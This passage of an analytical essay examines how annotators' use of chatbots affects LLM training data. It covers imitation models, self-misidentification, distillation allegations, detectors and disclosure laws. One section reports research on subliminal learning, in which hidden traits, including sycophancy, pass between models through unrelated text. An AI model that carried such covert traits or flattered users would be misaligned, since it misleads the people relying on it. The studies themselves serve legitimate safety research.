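| **The other chatbot answers correctly** | It learns to say what it knows | It learns to state a fact it lacks |
| **The other chatbot says "I don't know"** | It learns to decline a question it could answer | It learns to admit ignorance |

OpenAI had worked hard to get its models to abstain when they lacked an answer. A model that copies those abstentions learns where the GPT model's knowledge ends, which may be a poor guide to its own limits. The mismatch is probably smaller than with a reference library, since chatbots learn from much of the same web text.

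When an annotator only asks a chatbot to tidy up an answer, the gap is as wide as it would have been without AI, but the edit can change how certain the answer sounds. If an annotator writes "I think it was 1879 but I'm not sure" and the chatbot shortens this to "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879", the model is trained on an answer that expresses certainty nobody had. The chatbot may also add a detail that the annotator doesn't check, such as the name of the bridge's designer.

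### Imitators of ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily style passes from one model to another. The researchers fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

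The imitators did no better than the models they started from on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. They improved when they started from a larger model, but not when they were trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. The crowd workers mostly missed such errors, much as the Prolific workers found the fewest mistakes in the most assertive answers.

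Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one test, and a model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. The examples were too few to contain most of the facts in the test, so they probably taught the model to use knowledge it already had.

These imitation models were far weaker than ChatGPT. A leading lab's model today may contain as much knowledge as the chatbot its annotators paste from, so it would be less likely to copy the chatbot's style while getting the content wrong.

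### Models that give the wrong name

Models sometimes say that another company made them, which can suggest that they were trained on text copied from that company's model. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found this in 7 of 27 models. They attributed it to hallucination rather than copying, because the models' outputs differed a lot from those of the models they claimed to be. This difference is good evidence that nobody had simply relabelled ChatGPT, but some of the training data could still have come from ChatGPT, since a model could learn the name from a small share of its examples and still write differently.

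A larger survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Which wrong names a model gives is better evidence of the cause than how often it gives them. When three versions of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time. Another model, Perceptron Mk1, gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but the names covered more than a dozen identities, so it seems to have had no settled identity.

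Distillation is a plausible explanation for Kimi's behavior. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). But Claude sometimes identifies itself as Qwen or DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. Chatbot conversations on web pages are a more likely cause of that than distillation, and they could have affected Kimi too.

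*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested whether a newer version, Kimi K3, had picked up more than Claude's name. With no instructions, K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on 17 July 2026. But it promised to be direct or honest "with you", a phrase typical of Claude, in only 11% of its answers to a set of test scenarios, whether or not the researchers told it that it was Claude. One Claude model did so in 88%. On 20 July, K3 gave its own name every time, apparently because Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

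The name a model gives itself is a poor test of where its training data came from, because a developer can easily replace "Claude" throughout the training text or add demonstrations with the right answer. The non-profit Ai2 added such demonstrations for its OLMo 2 models. Its dataset *olmo 2 hard coded* includes the question "Are you ChatGPT?" with a negative answer. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) used leading questions and role-play to get models to misidentify themselves. They found that the rate of misidentification fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen 3.5-Plus to 14% for 3.6-Plus.

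When a model calls itself by a rival's name, its lab has a reason to inspect its demonstrations. But a model that gives its own name may have learned from just as much pasted text, because most answers an annotator would paste, such as one about the Tay Bridge, don't mention which model wrote them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from unrelated text, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

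The main condition for a trait to pass from a teacher model to a student is that both come from the same pretrained model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. When two models start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the text is about.

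Later work has confirmed the effect but suggests it is less consistent. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per teacher and found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. One Qwen student gave Donald Trump's name in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control. Some students, however, became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

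The same-model condition isn't absolute either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between small models with different starting weights and training data, and even different architectures, though it was usually tiny. Among students that beat every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and 0.8 points when the two Pythia models had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

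The training method matters as well. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named cats 3% of the time when they adjusted all its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on to the weights, known as a low-rank adapter. Adding distinct examples also strengthened the effect, much more than repeating the same ones did. Most demonstrations of subliminal learning have used tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

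Ordinary answers, which are closer to annotation work than number lists are, can also carry a trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 general instructions, leaving out anything about counting or spelling. A student model trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, and to 59.8% when they restricted training to the attention layers. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%.

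If an annotator pastes ChatGPT's answers into an OpenAI project, a habit such as flattery could in principle pass to the new model, even through answers that flatter nobody, provided the new model shares its pretrained base with ChatGPT. Dubiński and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophancy passed between models this way, but one teacher model wrote every training example in those experiments. On a real project, pasted answers would come from several chatbots and be mixed with many human ones, which should weaken any single trait considerably.

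Reviewers wouldn't notice such a trait by reading the text, but the text contains evidence of it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would make a set of number lists most probable. In 18 of 20 attempts, the instruction they found named the teacher model's favourite animal.

### Model collapse

People sometimes cite "model collapse" as the main danger of AI-written training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new copy on the previous copy's output for several generations. The text got steadily worse. Rare material disappears first, because each generation learns only from what the previous one wrote. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every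 generation's training data, the damage was much smaller.

Admissions of ignorance are an example of rare material. Suppose 3% of human demonstrations say "I don't know", and a model trained on any dataset says it half as often as it appears in the data. If each new model learns only from the previous one's answers, the rate in the data halves every round and falls below 0.1% after five.

Now suppose annotators write two thirds of the answers in every round themselves and paste the other third from the latest model. If a is the rate of admissions in the data, it settles where

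a = ⅔ × 3% + ⅓ × (a / 2)

which gives 2.4%. That's a loss of a fifth, which a lab might want to correct, but it doesn't keep growing. Fresh human answers arrive in every round, and the pretrained model underneath has still learned from a vast amount of other text. Collapse in the original sense needs most of that human supply to stop.

### When the lab provides the AI

Some projects openly give annotators AI help. The lab then knows which text came from a model, but the help can still change what annotators decide. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 350 annotators (410 in a longer version of the paper) and 7,000 annotations. The annotators read excerpts from community conversations, including some about COVID-19 vaccines, and chose which themes applied. Some worked alone, while others saw suggested labels from GPT-4 or Llama.

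The suggestions didn't save time. On the vaccine excerpts, annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Annotators who had suggestions generally reported more confidence in their answers, but they failed simple checks of understanding about as often as those who didn't.

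Seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed annotators' labels a great deal. When annotators worked alone, a majority of the five people who read each excerpt chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this change. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, people basing their vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

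Reasonable people can disagree about these themes, so the shift doesn't prove that the labels got worse, but it does undermine two common measures of quality. Annotators agreed with each other more often because they had all seen the same suggestions. GPT-4 also seemed to get better at the task. When Schroeder and colleagues graded it against labels from unaided annotators, it scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions, it scored 0.79. A lab that trained a model on the assisted labels would mostly be teaching it GPT-4's opinions, even though humans had submitted the labels.

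AI can also help by criticising an answer instead of proposing one. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those written by paid humans 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they were not accepting everything it wrote.

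An annotator only has to approve a suggested label, whereas a critique points out a particular fault to look for. Critiques work well for code, because a programmer can run the code to see whether the bug is real. But if a critique corrects the year the Tay Bridge fell from 1881 to 1879, the annotator still has to look up the date, and an annotator with three minutes may just accept the correction.

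## How do labs and vendors control where annotators' answers come from?

Labs and vendors can check the source of an answer at several points, from hiring the annotator to auditing the finished dataset. They need provenance, a record of who wrote each answer and with which sources and tools. Most of their controls only help establish whether the right person wrote the text, and few record what that person looked up.

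### Who is using the account?

Outlier, Scale AI's platform, asks new users for their name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts that have already passed these checks.

Outlier's pay depends on the worker's country, so an account registered in Canada or Spain is worth more than one registered in Kenya or India. Some account owners let another person do the work and split the earnings. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as one of these owners, offered 40% of the account's earnings, and spoke to six people in Kenya who responded. One showed them a Canadian account he had worked on the week before and said its owner let him keep half the pay.

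The size of this market is unknown. One messaging group had about 1,000 members, but some of the offers were scams. The reporters paid $100 for an account they never received. The checks seem to stop some people. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. It didn't directly say whether it can be certain that the people who sign up are the ones doing the work.

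If the training record attributes the date of the Tay Bridge collapse to a historian in Toronto, the lab may trust the date because of the historian's degree. But someone else may have typed it using the historian's account, and that person may know just as much about Victorian bridges or nothing at all. Entry tests have the same weakness, because they measure only the person who took them. A vendor's accuracy statistics for the account may also combine the work of several people.

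Traded accounts also weaken the threat of dismissal, because someone who can move to another account has much less to lose.

Checking identity repeatedly would catch more of these handovers than checking it once. It would also require annotators to give a vendor more personal data, and honest annotators could lose work if the system wrongly flagged them.

### Asking people not to use AI

Most vendors and platforms also have written rules against AI use. Prolific tells participants not to use AI tools or language models in studies. The opinion article *Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?* argues that enforcing such bans is probably futile because detection is an arms race, and that people barred from using AI could fall behind those allowed to use it. It recommends that platforms openly build AI into the work and train people to use it.

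The best controlled evidence suggests that a ban has a fairly small effect. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed their study of Mechanical Turk with a similar task on Prolific, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). Each participant summarised one of 16 medical abstracts in at least 100 words.

In the first part, 161 people received no instructions about AI. A classifier like the one in the Mechanical Turk study, but trained on GPT-4's summaries as well as ChatGPT's, attributed 33% of the new summaries to AI, and two other estimates were both 35%. The classifier didn't use data on pasting, but it flagged 55% of the summaries from people who had pasted text and only 9% of the others, which suggests that it was detecting actual AI use.

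In the second part, the researchers randomly assigned 720 people to nine groups of about 80. They made no request about AI to a third of the people and gently asked another third to summarise the abstract in their own words. They directly told the remaining third not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and warned that they would be monitoring for it. Within each third, some people could work as they liked, some saw the abstract only as an image so they couldn't copy its text, and some worked on a page that disabled copying and pasting.

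The researchers measured AI use with the classifier, a survey after the task, and two strict clues. They promised survey takers that admitting AI use wouldn't affect their pay or account. The clues were finishing implausibly fast and pasting text with the extra blank lines that ChatGPT's website sometimes added.

| Request | Obstacle | Classifier's estimate | Admitted using AI | Caught by strict clues |
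|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| None | Image | 21.5% | 10.4% | 2.6% |
| None | No pasting | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Gentle | None | 28.5% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| Gentle | Image | 19.8% | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| Gentle | No pasting | 19.3% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Direct | None | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Direct | Image | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Direct | No pasting | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

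A direct ban combined with either obstacle lowered the classifier's estimate of AI use from 27.6% to about 16%. Veselovsky and colleagues call this a reduction of nearly half, though it is closer to 43%. Averaged over the three obstacle conditions, the direct ban reduced estimated AI use by about 6 percentage points and the gentle request by about 2. Only the gentle request had no statistically significant effect.

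The direct ban alone seems to have reduced admitted AI use more than actual use. Among people who faced no obstacles, the ban lowered the classifier's estimate of AI use by less than 4 points, but the share who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. The strict clues flagged 7.1% of the group given only the ban, more than twice the share who admitted it. These groups are small, so the figures are uncertain, but if a vendor bans AI and then surveys its annotators, the survey will probably make the ban look more successful than it was.

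### What the obstacles cost

Each obstacle reduced AI use by 7 or 8 percentage points on average, slightly more than the direct ban did. A vendor can build such obstacles into its writing tool, but they may work less well today. The journal version of the study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, notes that ChatGPT gained the ability to read images while the researchers were writing it up.

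The obstacles also hinder honest work. Annotators who rely on screen readers have trouble using text in an image. Those who can't paste have to retype long chemical names or web addresses, and may introduce errors. Disabling paste also stops annotators from copying passages out of reference works, but it can't make them check facts such as dates.

To see whether less AI use meant worse summaries, the researchers counted how many of an abstract's key terms each summary kept, such as those naming the patients, the treatment and the outcome. Summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40.1% of them, compared with 31.2% for those it attributed to people. The direct ban reduced the number of key terms kept by 5.8%, and the result was similar among summaries that seemed human-written. The researchers suspect that the ban also made people reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. The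 other measures had no significant effect on key terms.

This count is only a rough measure of quality. A summary can contain all the right terms and still state the opposite of the finding, and people can raise their count by copying the abstract's wording.

AI-written summaries were also much more alike than human ones. Pairs summarizing the same abstract scored 45.6% on a measure of shared word sequence, compared with 27.1% for human pairs. They were also more similar on a second measure, which compares meaning as well as wording. But none of the bans or obstacles made the full set of summaries significantly more varied, perhaps because they removed too few of the AI-written ones.

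For a lab, similar wording matters less than similar mistakes, such as a hundred annotators copying the same wrong gallon conversion from one chatbot.

The experiment dates from July 2023, and its participants earned about £10 an hour for a one-off task. They had no long-term contract to lose, and the abstract contained every fact they needed. The 43% reduction is therefore better evidence that these measures can work than of how well they would work on a lab's project.

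### Watching the clock and the keyboard

Vendors can also monitor how long an annotator takes and what they paste. In the Prolific experiment, a response was suspicious if it took less time than someone who reads 400 words a minute and types 80 would need. That person would take two and a quarter minutes to read a 400-word abstract and type a 100-word summary, so anyone faster almost certainly either hadn't read the abstract or hadn't typed the summary themselves.

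A threshold this low produces few false accusations but misses most AI use. When AI use was neither banned nor obstructed, the two strict clues together flagged 10.9% of people, while the classifier estimated AI use at 27.6%. Raising the threshold would catch more AI users but also wrongly flag more people who read quickly or know the subject.

Disabling pasting in the writing tool made monitoring less useful, because one of the two strict clues to AI use depended on pasted text. When the researchers banned AI and disabled pasting, the strict clues revealed no AI use, though the classifier still attributed 15.8% of the summaries to AI. A vendor therefore has to choose between preventing pasting and using it to detect AI.

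Speed had the same problem. People who admitted using AI finished in 22% less time than the others, but where there were obstacles, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The survey about drones found no sign that suspected AI users were faster.

Monitoring adds to the deadline pressure on annotators. They may miss the vendor's target time if they work slowly, but speeding up may make them look like they are using a chatbot. Logs of keystrokes and open windows also record private activity, and often don't show what the annotator read in another tab.

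### Links to sources

Requiring annotators to link to their sources is the most direct way to find out what they looked up. If the demonstration about the Tay Bridge links to an encyclopedia entry, a reviewer can check the date it gives in seconds. The lab also learns that the annotator looked up the date instead of recalling it, which the lab needs to know to work out whether the model has learned the fact.

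A link may show that a page supports the answer, but not that the annotator read the page before writing. An annotator who already knew the answer may search for a suitable page afterwards, and one who got it from a chatbot may submit a link that the chatbot supplied. If every answer needs a link, the record doesn't distinguish what annotators knew from what they looked up. A lab could avoid this by letting annotators mark a fact as "from memory" without penalty.

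The usefulness of links also depends on which sources the rules allow. The leaked list of websites for work on Claude seems to have been based more on licensing than reliability, so an annotator who followed it might have had to cite a worse source than the one they used.

Collecting links also takes time, and annotators who earn a fixed amount per answer aren't paid extra for it unless the vendor raises the rate.

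### Questions with known answers

Planted questions with known answers test accuracy, whatever the cause of a mistake, and they can expose an annotator who never checks anything.

Suppose one task in 20 is a planted question, so that an annotator sees ten of them in 200 tasks. If a careless annotator gets 30% of such questions wrong and a careful one gets 5% wrong, these are the chances that a vendor would dismiss them under two different rules:

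| Rule | Careless annotator | Careful annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss after one mistake | 97% | 40% |
| Dismiss after three mistakes | 62% | 1% |

Many careful annotators would lose their jobs under the stricter rule. The second rule is much fairer, but more than a third of careless annotators would still have their jobs after 200 tasks.

Planted questions are of little use for checking where an answer came from, because an annotator who copies a correct date from ChatGPT passes just as one who remembers it does. The questions also need a reliable answer key, or they will penalise annotators who research carefully, as the oganesson question in Humanity's Last Exam would have done.

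Test questions with known answers work best on tasks with one right answer, such as comparisons in which one reply gives the wrong year. They are much harder to create for requests for advice or a business plan. A lab that cares about honesty could also include questions whose answers nobody can find, to see whether annotators admit they don't know.

### Detectors and false accusations

A reviewer who suspects that a chatbot wrote an answer may run it through a detector. Companies that sell detectors often claim very high accuracy. For example, in Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the author ran an Anthropic legal document through the detector Pangram, which labelled it as AI-written. Taking Pangram's accuracy claims at face value, the author put the probability that this was right at about 99.99%.

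The probability that a flagged answer is AI-written depends on how common AI-written answers are, as well as on the detector's error rate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. In a batch of 1,000 answers, 50 of them AI-written, it would flag about 48 of the AI-written answers and 10 of the human ones, so roughly one flag in six would be wrong.

The risk of a false accusation grows with the number of answers a person submits. If a detector wrongly flags about 1% of human answers and its errors fall at random, 95% of honest annotators who each submit 300 answers would have at least one flagged. Even if it wrongly flagged only one human answer in 10,000, about 3% of those annotators would have an answer flagged, or about 300 people on a project with 10,000 honest annotators.

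A detector's errors are unlikely to be random. A person whose normal style resembles a chatbot's may have many answers flagged, so repeated flags from one detector are weaker evidence than they seem. Reviewers need different kinds of evidence, such as a paste log, an implausible completion time and a mistake that chatbots typically make. This is the best argument for the rule on OpenAI's projects that reviewers should judge the overall pattern and not use detectors.

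Few studies have measured how well AI detectors work on annotation, and their results are old. When Veselovsky and colleagues tested their own classifier, more than 99% of the texts it flagged were AI-written, and it caught more than 96.5% of the AI-written texts. But the training and test data came from the same 16 abstracts and the same chatbots. Results from GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, differed from the classifier's on about one summary in seven. Chatbots and detectors have both changed a lot since then, so these figures don't show how accurate current detectors are. Developers' own tests may not include the kind of writing annotators do.

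Human reviewers make mistakes too, and they can check only a small share of the work. Pattern-based review is fairer only if annotators can see the evidence and respond to it. OpenAI's contractors can't, because reviewers aren't allowed to tell them what looked suspicious. This makes it harder for innocent contractors to prove that they wrote their own answers.

### Auditing the finished data

Once a dataset is complete, a lab can estimate how much of it AI wrote without deciding who wrote each answer. This avoids false accusations, and a simple correction can account for the detector's errors:

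true share = (share flagged − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here f is the share of human answers that the detector wrongly flags, and m is the share of AI answers that it misses. If a detector flags 8% of a dataset, with f at 2% and m at 10%, the true share of AI answers is about 6.8%. In the first part of the Prolific experiment, this correction raised the estimate from 33.3% to 35.4%.

The correction works only if the error rates are right for that dataset. If f is actually 5%, perhaps because specialists write more formally than the people in the detector's test data, the true share in the example is only 3.5%. A lab could measure f by having some annotators write answers under supervision.

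An audit can also compare answers with one another. A reviewer may see nothing odd in a single summary, but a set of summaries that share nearly half their word sequence stands out. The same comparison could reveal that all the gallon conversions use 3.785 litres, whether the figure came from a chatbot or a bad website.

Auditors have to check the answers against sources to find out whether they are true, as FutureHouse did for Humanity's Last Exam. They then repeat much of the annotators' research, often because nobody recorded it the first time. An audit at this stage does annotators little harm unless the vendor uses it to withhold pay for work it has already accepted.

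### What labs say in public

Outsiders know about these controls mainly from open datasets, leaked documents and interviews. The written rules show what companies told people to do, which isn't always what people did.

Vendors' statements about their own safeguards are weaker evidence. None of the statements from Outlier, Mercor and Scale AI includes how many AI-written answers the controls catch, how many honest annotators they wrongly flag, or how often appeals succeed.

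Labs disclose very little about how people produce their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 items of information. Three of the items concern human-generated data: its five largest sources, the instructions given to workers, and workers' pay, location and protections.

These three items are among 34 about the resources used to build a model, including computing power and energy use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 out of 34, while Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. OpenAI submitted its own report on all 100 items. Anthropic and xAI didn't, so the researchers searched model cards, papers and company websites, and the two companies' low scores also reflect information missing from those sources.

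IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, which suggests that a company can disclose most of this information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the items and made others stricter, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive.

In a notice about how it trains its models, Anthropic says that human reviewers judge answers for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. To understand how they assess accuracy, a reader would also need to know whether they may search the web and how much time they have.

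### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) clarifies that this includes content used for fine-tuning. Data that people label for the company, or generate for reinforcement learning, goes under "other sources of data", along with material such as scanned paper documents. The company only has to describe this data briefly in its own words.

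OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has two sentences on the data that OpenAI and its vendors create. OpenAI says the data is for a wide variety of tasks, and gives the example of experienced professionals who produced data representing real office work. The summary doesn't name the vendors or describe the professionals' qualifications, instructions, sources or use of AI.

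Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning" but doesn't identify who supplied it. The summary's category for other sources lists only physical texts that Anthropic acquired. The company may have counted annotators' work under another heading, such as private datasets from third parties, but a reader can't tell.

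*GPAI Training Transparency*, from a research group called the AI Accountability Lab, grades these summaries. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 a C, and both a D+ for usefulness. Several open models, including the Swiss Apertus, received an A or A+ for usefulness. The group found 80 summaries and listed 46 other models that it thinks should have one. Its grades cover the whole summary, and much of its criticism concerns copyright, so a high grade doesn't mean that a company explained how its annotators work.

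Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This may lead to fuller summaries, but the template doesn't cover annotators' instructions, time limits or research.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires a high-level summary of training datasets. According to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, the law doesn't specify penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published statements by the deadline, Davis+Gilbert reports, while xAI sued to challenge the law.

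The statements are brief. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers annotators in a phrase about information that users or "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified any specific dataset. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, gives about as little detail in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), where it says that it commissioned some of its datasets.

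Both laws also require companies to disclose whether they trained on AI-generated data. OpenAI's European summary lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models the company used to generate such data. OpenAI chose to use these models. If an annotator secretly pastes in an answer from another company's chatbot and nobody notices, the lab will count it as human work and have no reason to report it as AI-generated.

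## Can training be made to depend less on what annotators know?

A good provenance record shows the lab what an annotator looked up, but the model still doesn't have access to that material during training. Researchers have tried to address this by limiting the training answers to information the model already has, giving the model the material the annotator saw, and rewarding the model's own answers instead of training it to imitate other people's.

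### Trimming answers to fit the model

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta follows the principle that fine-tuning should get a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Meta took a passage from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. Llama 3 then answered the question several times and graded its answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal for that question.

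With this method, no annotator has to know when an obscure engineer was born. If the passage gives 1843 and Llama 3 keeps naming other years, Meta trains it on an example of declining to answer. But the passage may be wrong, as Meta acknowledged pretraining data often is. Meta therefore also collected a limited amount of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

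Most developers also have demonstrations that people have already written. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tested how training on better-informed answers affects a model's accuracy. The pretrained Llama 2 7B wrote biographies in which 39.1% of the facts were correct, or 55.4% when it could retrieve documents. A copy fine-tuned on the unaided biographies scored 37.9%, and one fine-tuned on those written with retrieval scored 35.7%, a small difference for a test on biographies of 183 people. When they trained a copy on comparisons in which the biography written with retrieval always beat the unaided one, the score fell to 23.5%, with about 35 wrong facts per biography. Raters who always prefer the researched answer could also make a model less accurate.

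Lin and colleagues then applied this to general instructions, using 3,200 answers from the OpenAssistant volunteers. A model sorted the instructions into those that need facts and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. They kept the human answers to the instructions that don't need facts. For the rest, the pretrained Llama 2 70B wrote new answers after seeing five similar human examples. The model trained on this mixture made 19.5 errors per biography instead of 26.8, and lost only about one correct fact. A judge model rated its general answers as highly as before. But the share of correct facts didn't improve on another set of factual questions.

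A pretrained model's own answers can also contain inventions, so replacing human text with them may swap one problem for another. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, kept the human answers and removed only the claims that the model found doubtful. Their method, UNIT, looks at the alternatives the model considers for each token of a claim:

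uncertainty = 1 − product over tokens of [ P(same meaning) / P(same meaning or contradiction) ]

If the model gives ten birth years equal probability and only one matches "1843", the ratio for the year is 1/10. The claim's uncertainty is then 0.9 if nothing else in it is in doubt. For "Paris is the capital of France", the uncertainty is close to zero.

UNIT labels the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset as unfamiliar. One version, UNIT-cut, deletes them and has another model rewrite what is left. The cutoff is relative, so UNIT-cut would delete a quarter of the claims even if the model being fine-tuned could already state them all correctly.

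When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on human-written answers from fields such as finance and biomedicine, 50% of the claims in its biographies were true. With UNIT-cut, 71% were true, but the model's informativeness score, measured against a reference model, was 10.0 out of 100 instead of 15.6. Some of this drop may reflect fewer invented details, since the judge had instructions to ignore whether the answers were true and so counted invented details as informative.

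The other version, UNIT-ref, leaves the answer unchanged and adds a "reflection" that lists the uncertain claims. An answer about the engineer would still give the year as 1843, followed by a note that the year is uncertain. Models learned to do this fairly well. When Wu and colleagues graded the notes against the uncertainty measure, the same Llama model had a balanced accuracy of about 69% (guessing gives 50%). When they graded the notes against actual errors, it had only 54%. Even the best possible cutoff on the uncertainty measure would have given about 64%, because models sometimes have low uncertainty about false claims and high uncertainty about true ones. The notes are therefore a step towards honesty, but a poor guide to which facts a user should check.

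### What the trimming costs

Becker and colleagues compared these methods, and two of their own, on one small model, Qwen 3 4B, with 3,468 OpenAssistant answers. Evidence Rewrite checks the pretrained model's answers against Wikipedia and removes anything Wikipedia doesn't support. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and asks the pretrained model five questions about each factual claim, asking each question twice. It keeps the claim if answers to at least two questions support it and answers to no more than two contradict it.

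These are the results for biographies of 500 people. The published percentages imply the numbers of unsupported claims:

| Training answers | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | People the model declined to describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
| FLAME | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 6 |
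| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

FLAME didn't help here, perhaps because a model this small gets too much wrong when it writes its own training answers. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones.

Recall Rewrite also made the model decline requests it could have handled. In an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly creative writing tasks with no facts to get wrong. The method also requires a lot of computation, since it needs up to ten answers for every claim and a stronger model to write the questions and judge the replies.

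The recall test gives a rare estimate of the knowledge gap in text that people wrote. About 21% of the factual claims in the OpenAssistant answers failed the test. That is lower than the 36% of database questions that Google's PaLM 2 couldn't answer, but still high for ordinary conversation. A larger model would presumably fail on fewer claims.

Becker and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the fair test of the hidden-information argument. They trained three copies of the model on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The pretrained model knew all the factual claims in the first copy's answers, half of those in the second's and none of those in the third's. The first copy declined to describe 214 of the 500 people, the second 13 and the third 4.

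All three had the same number of refusals to learn from, so the difference must come from the answers. A model can learn from the refusals to decline questions beyond its knowledge only when every answer stays within that knowledge. The answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop from 214 refusals to 13. This is better evidence than the forgetting experiments gave that demonstrations beyond a model's knowledge teach it to guess, though it comes from one small model.

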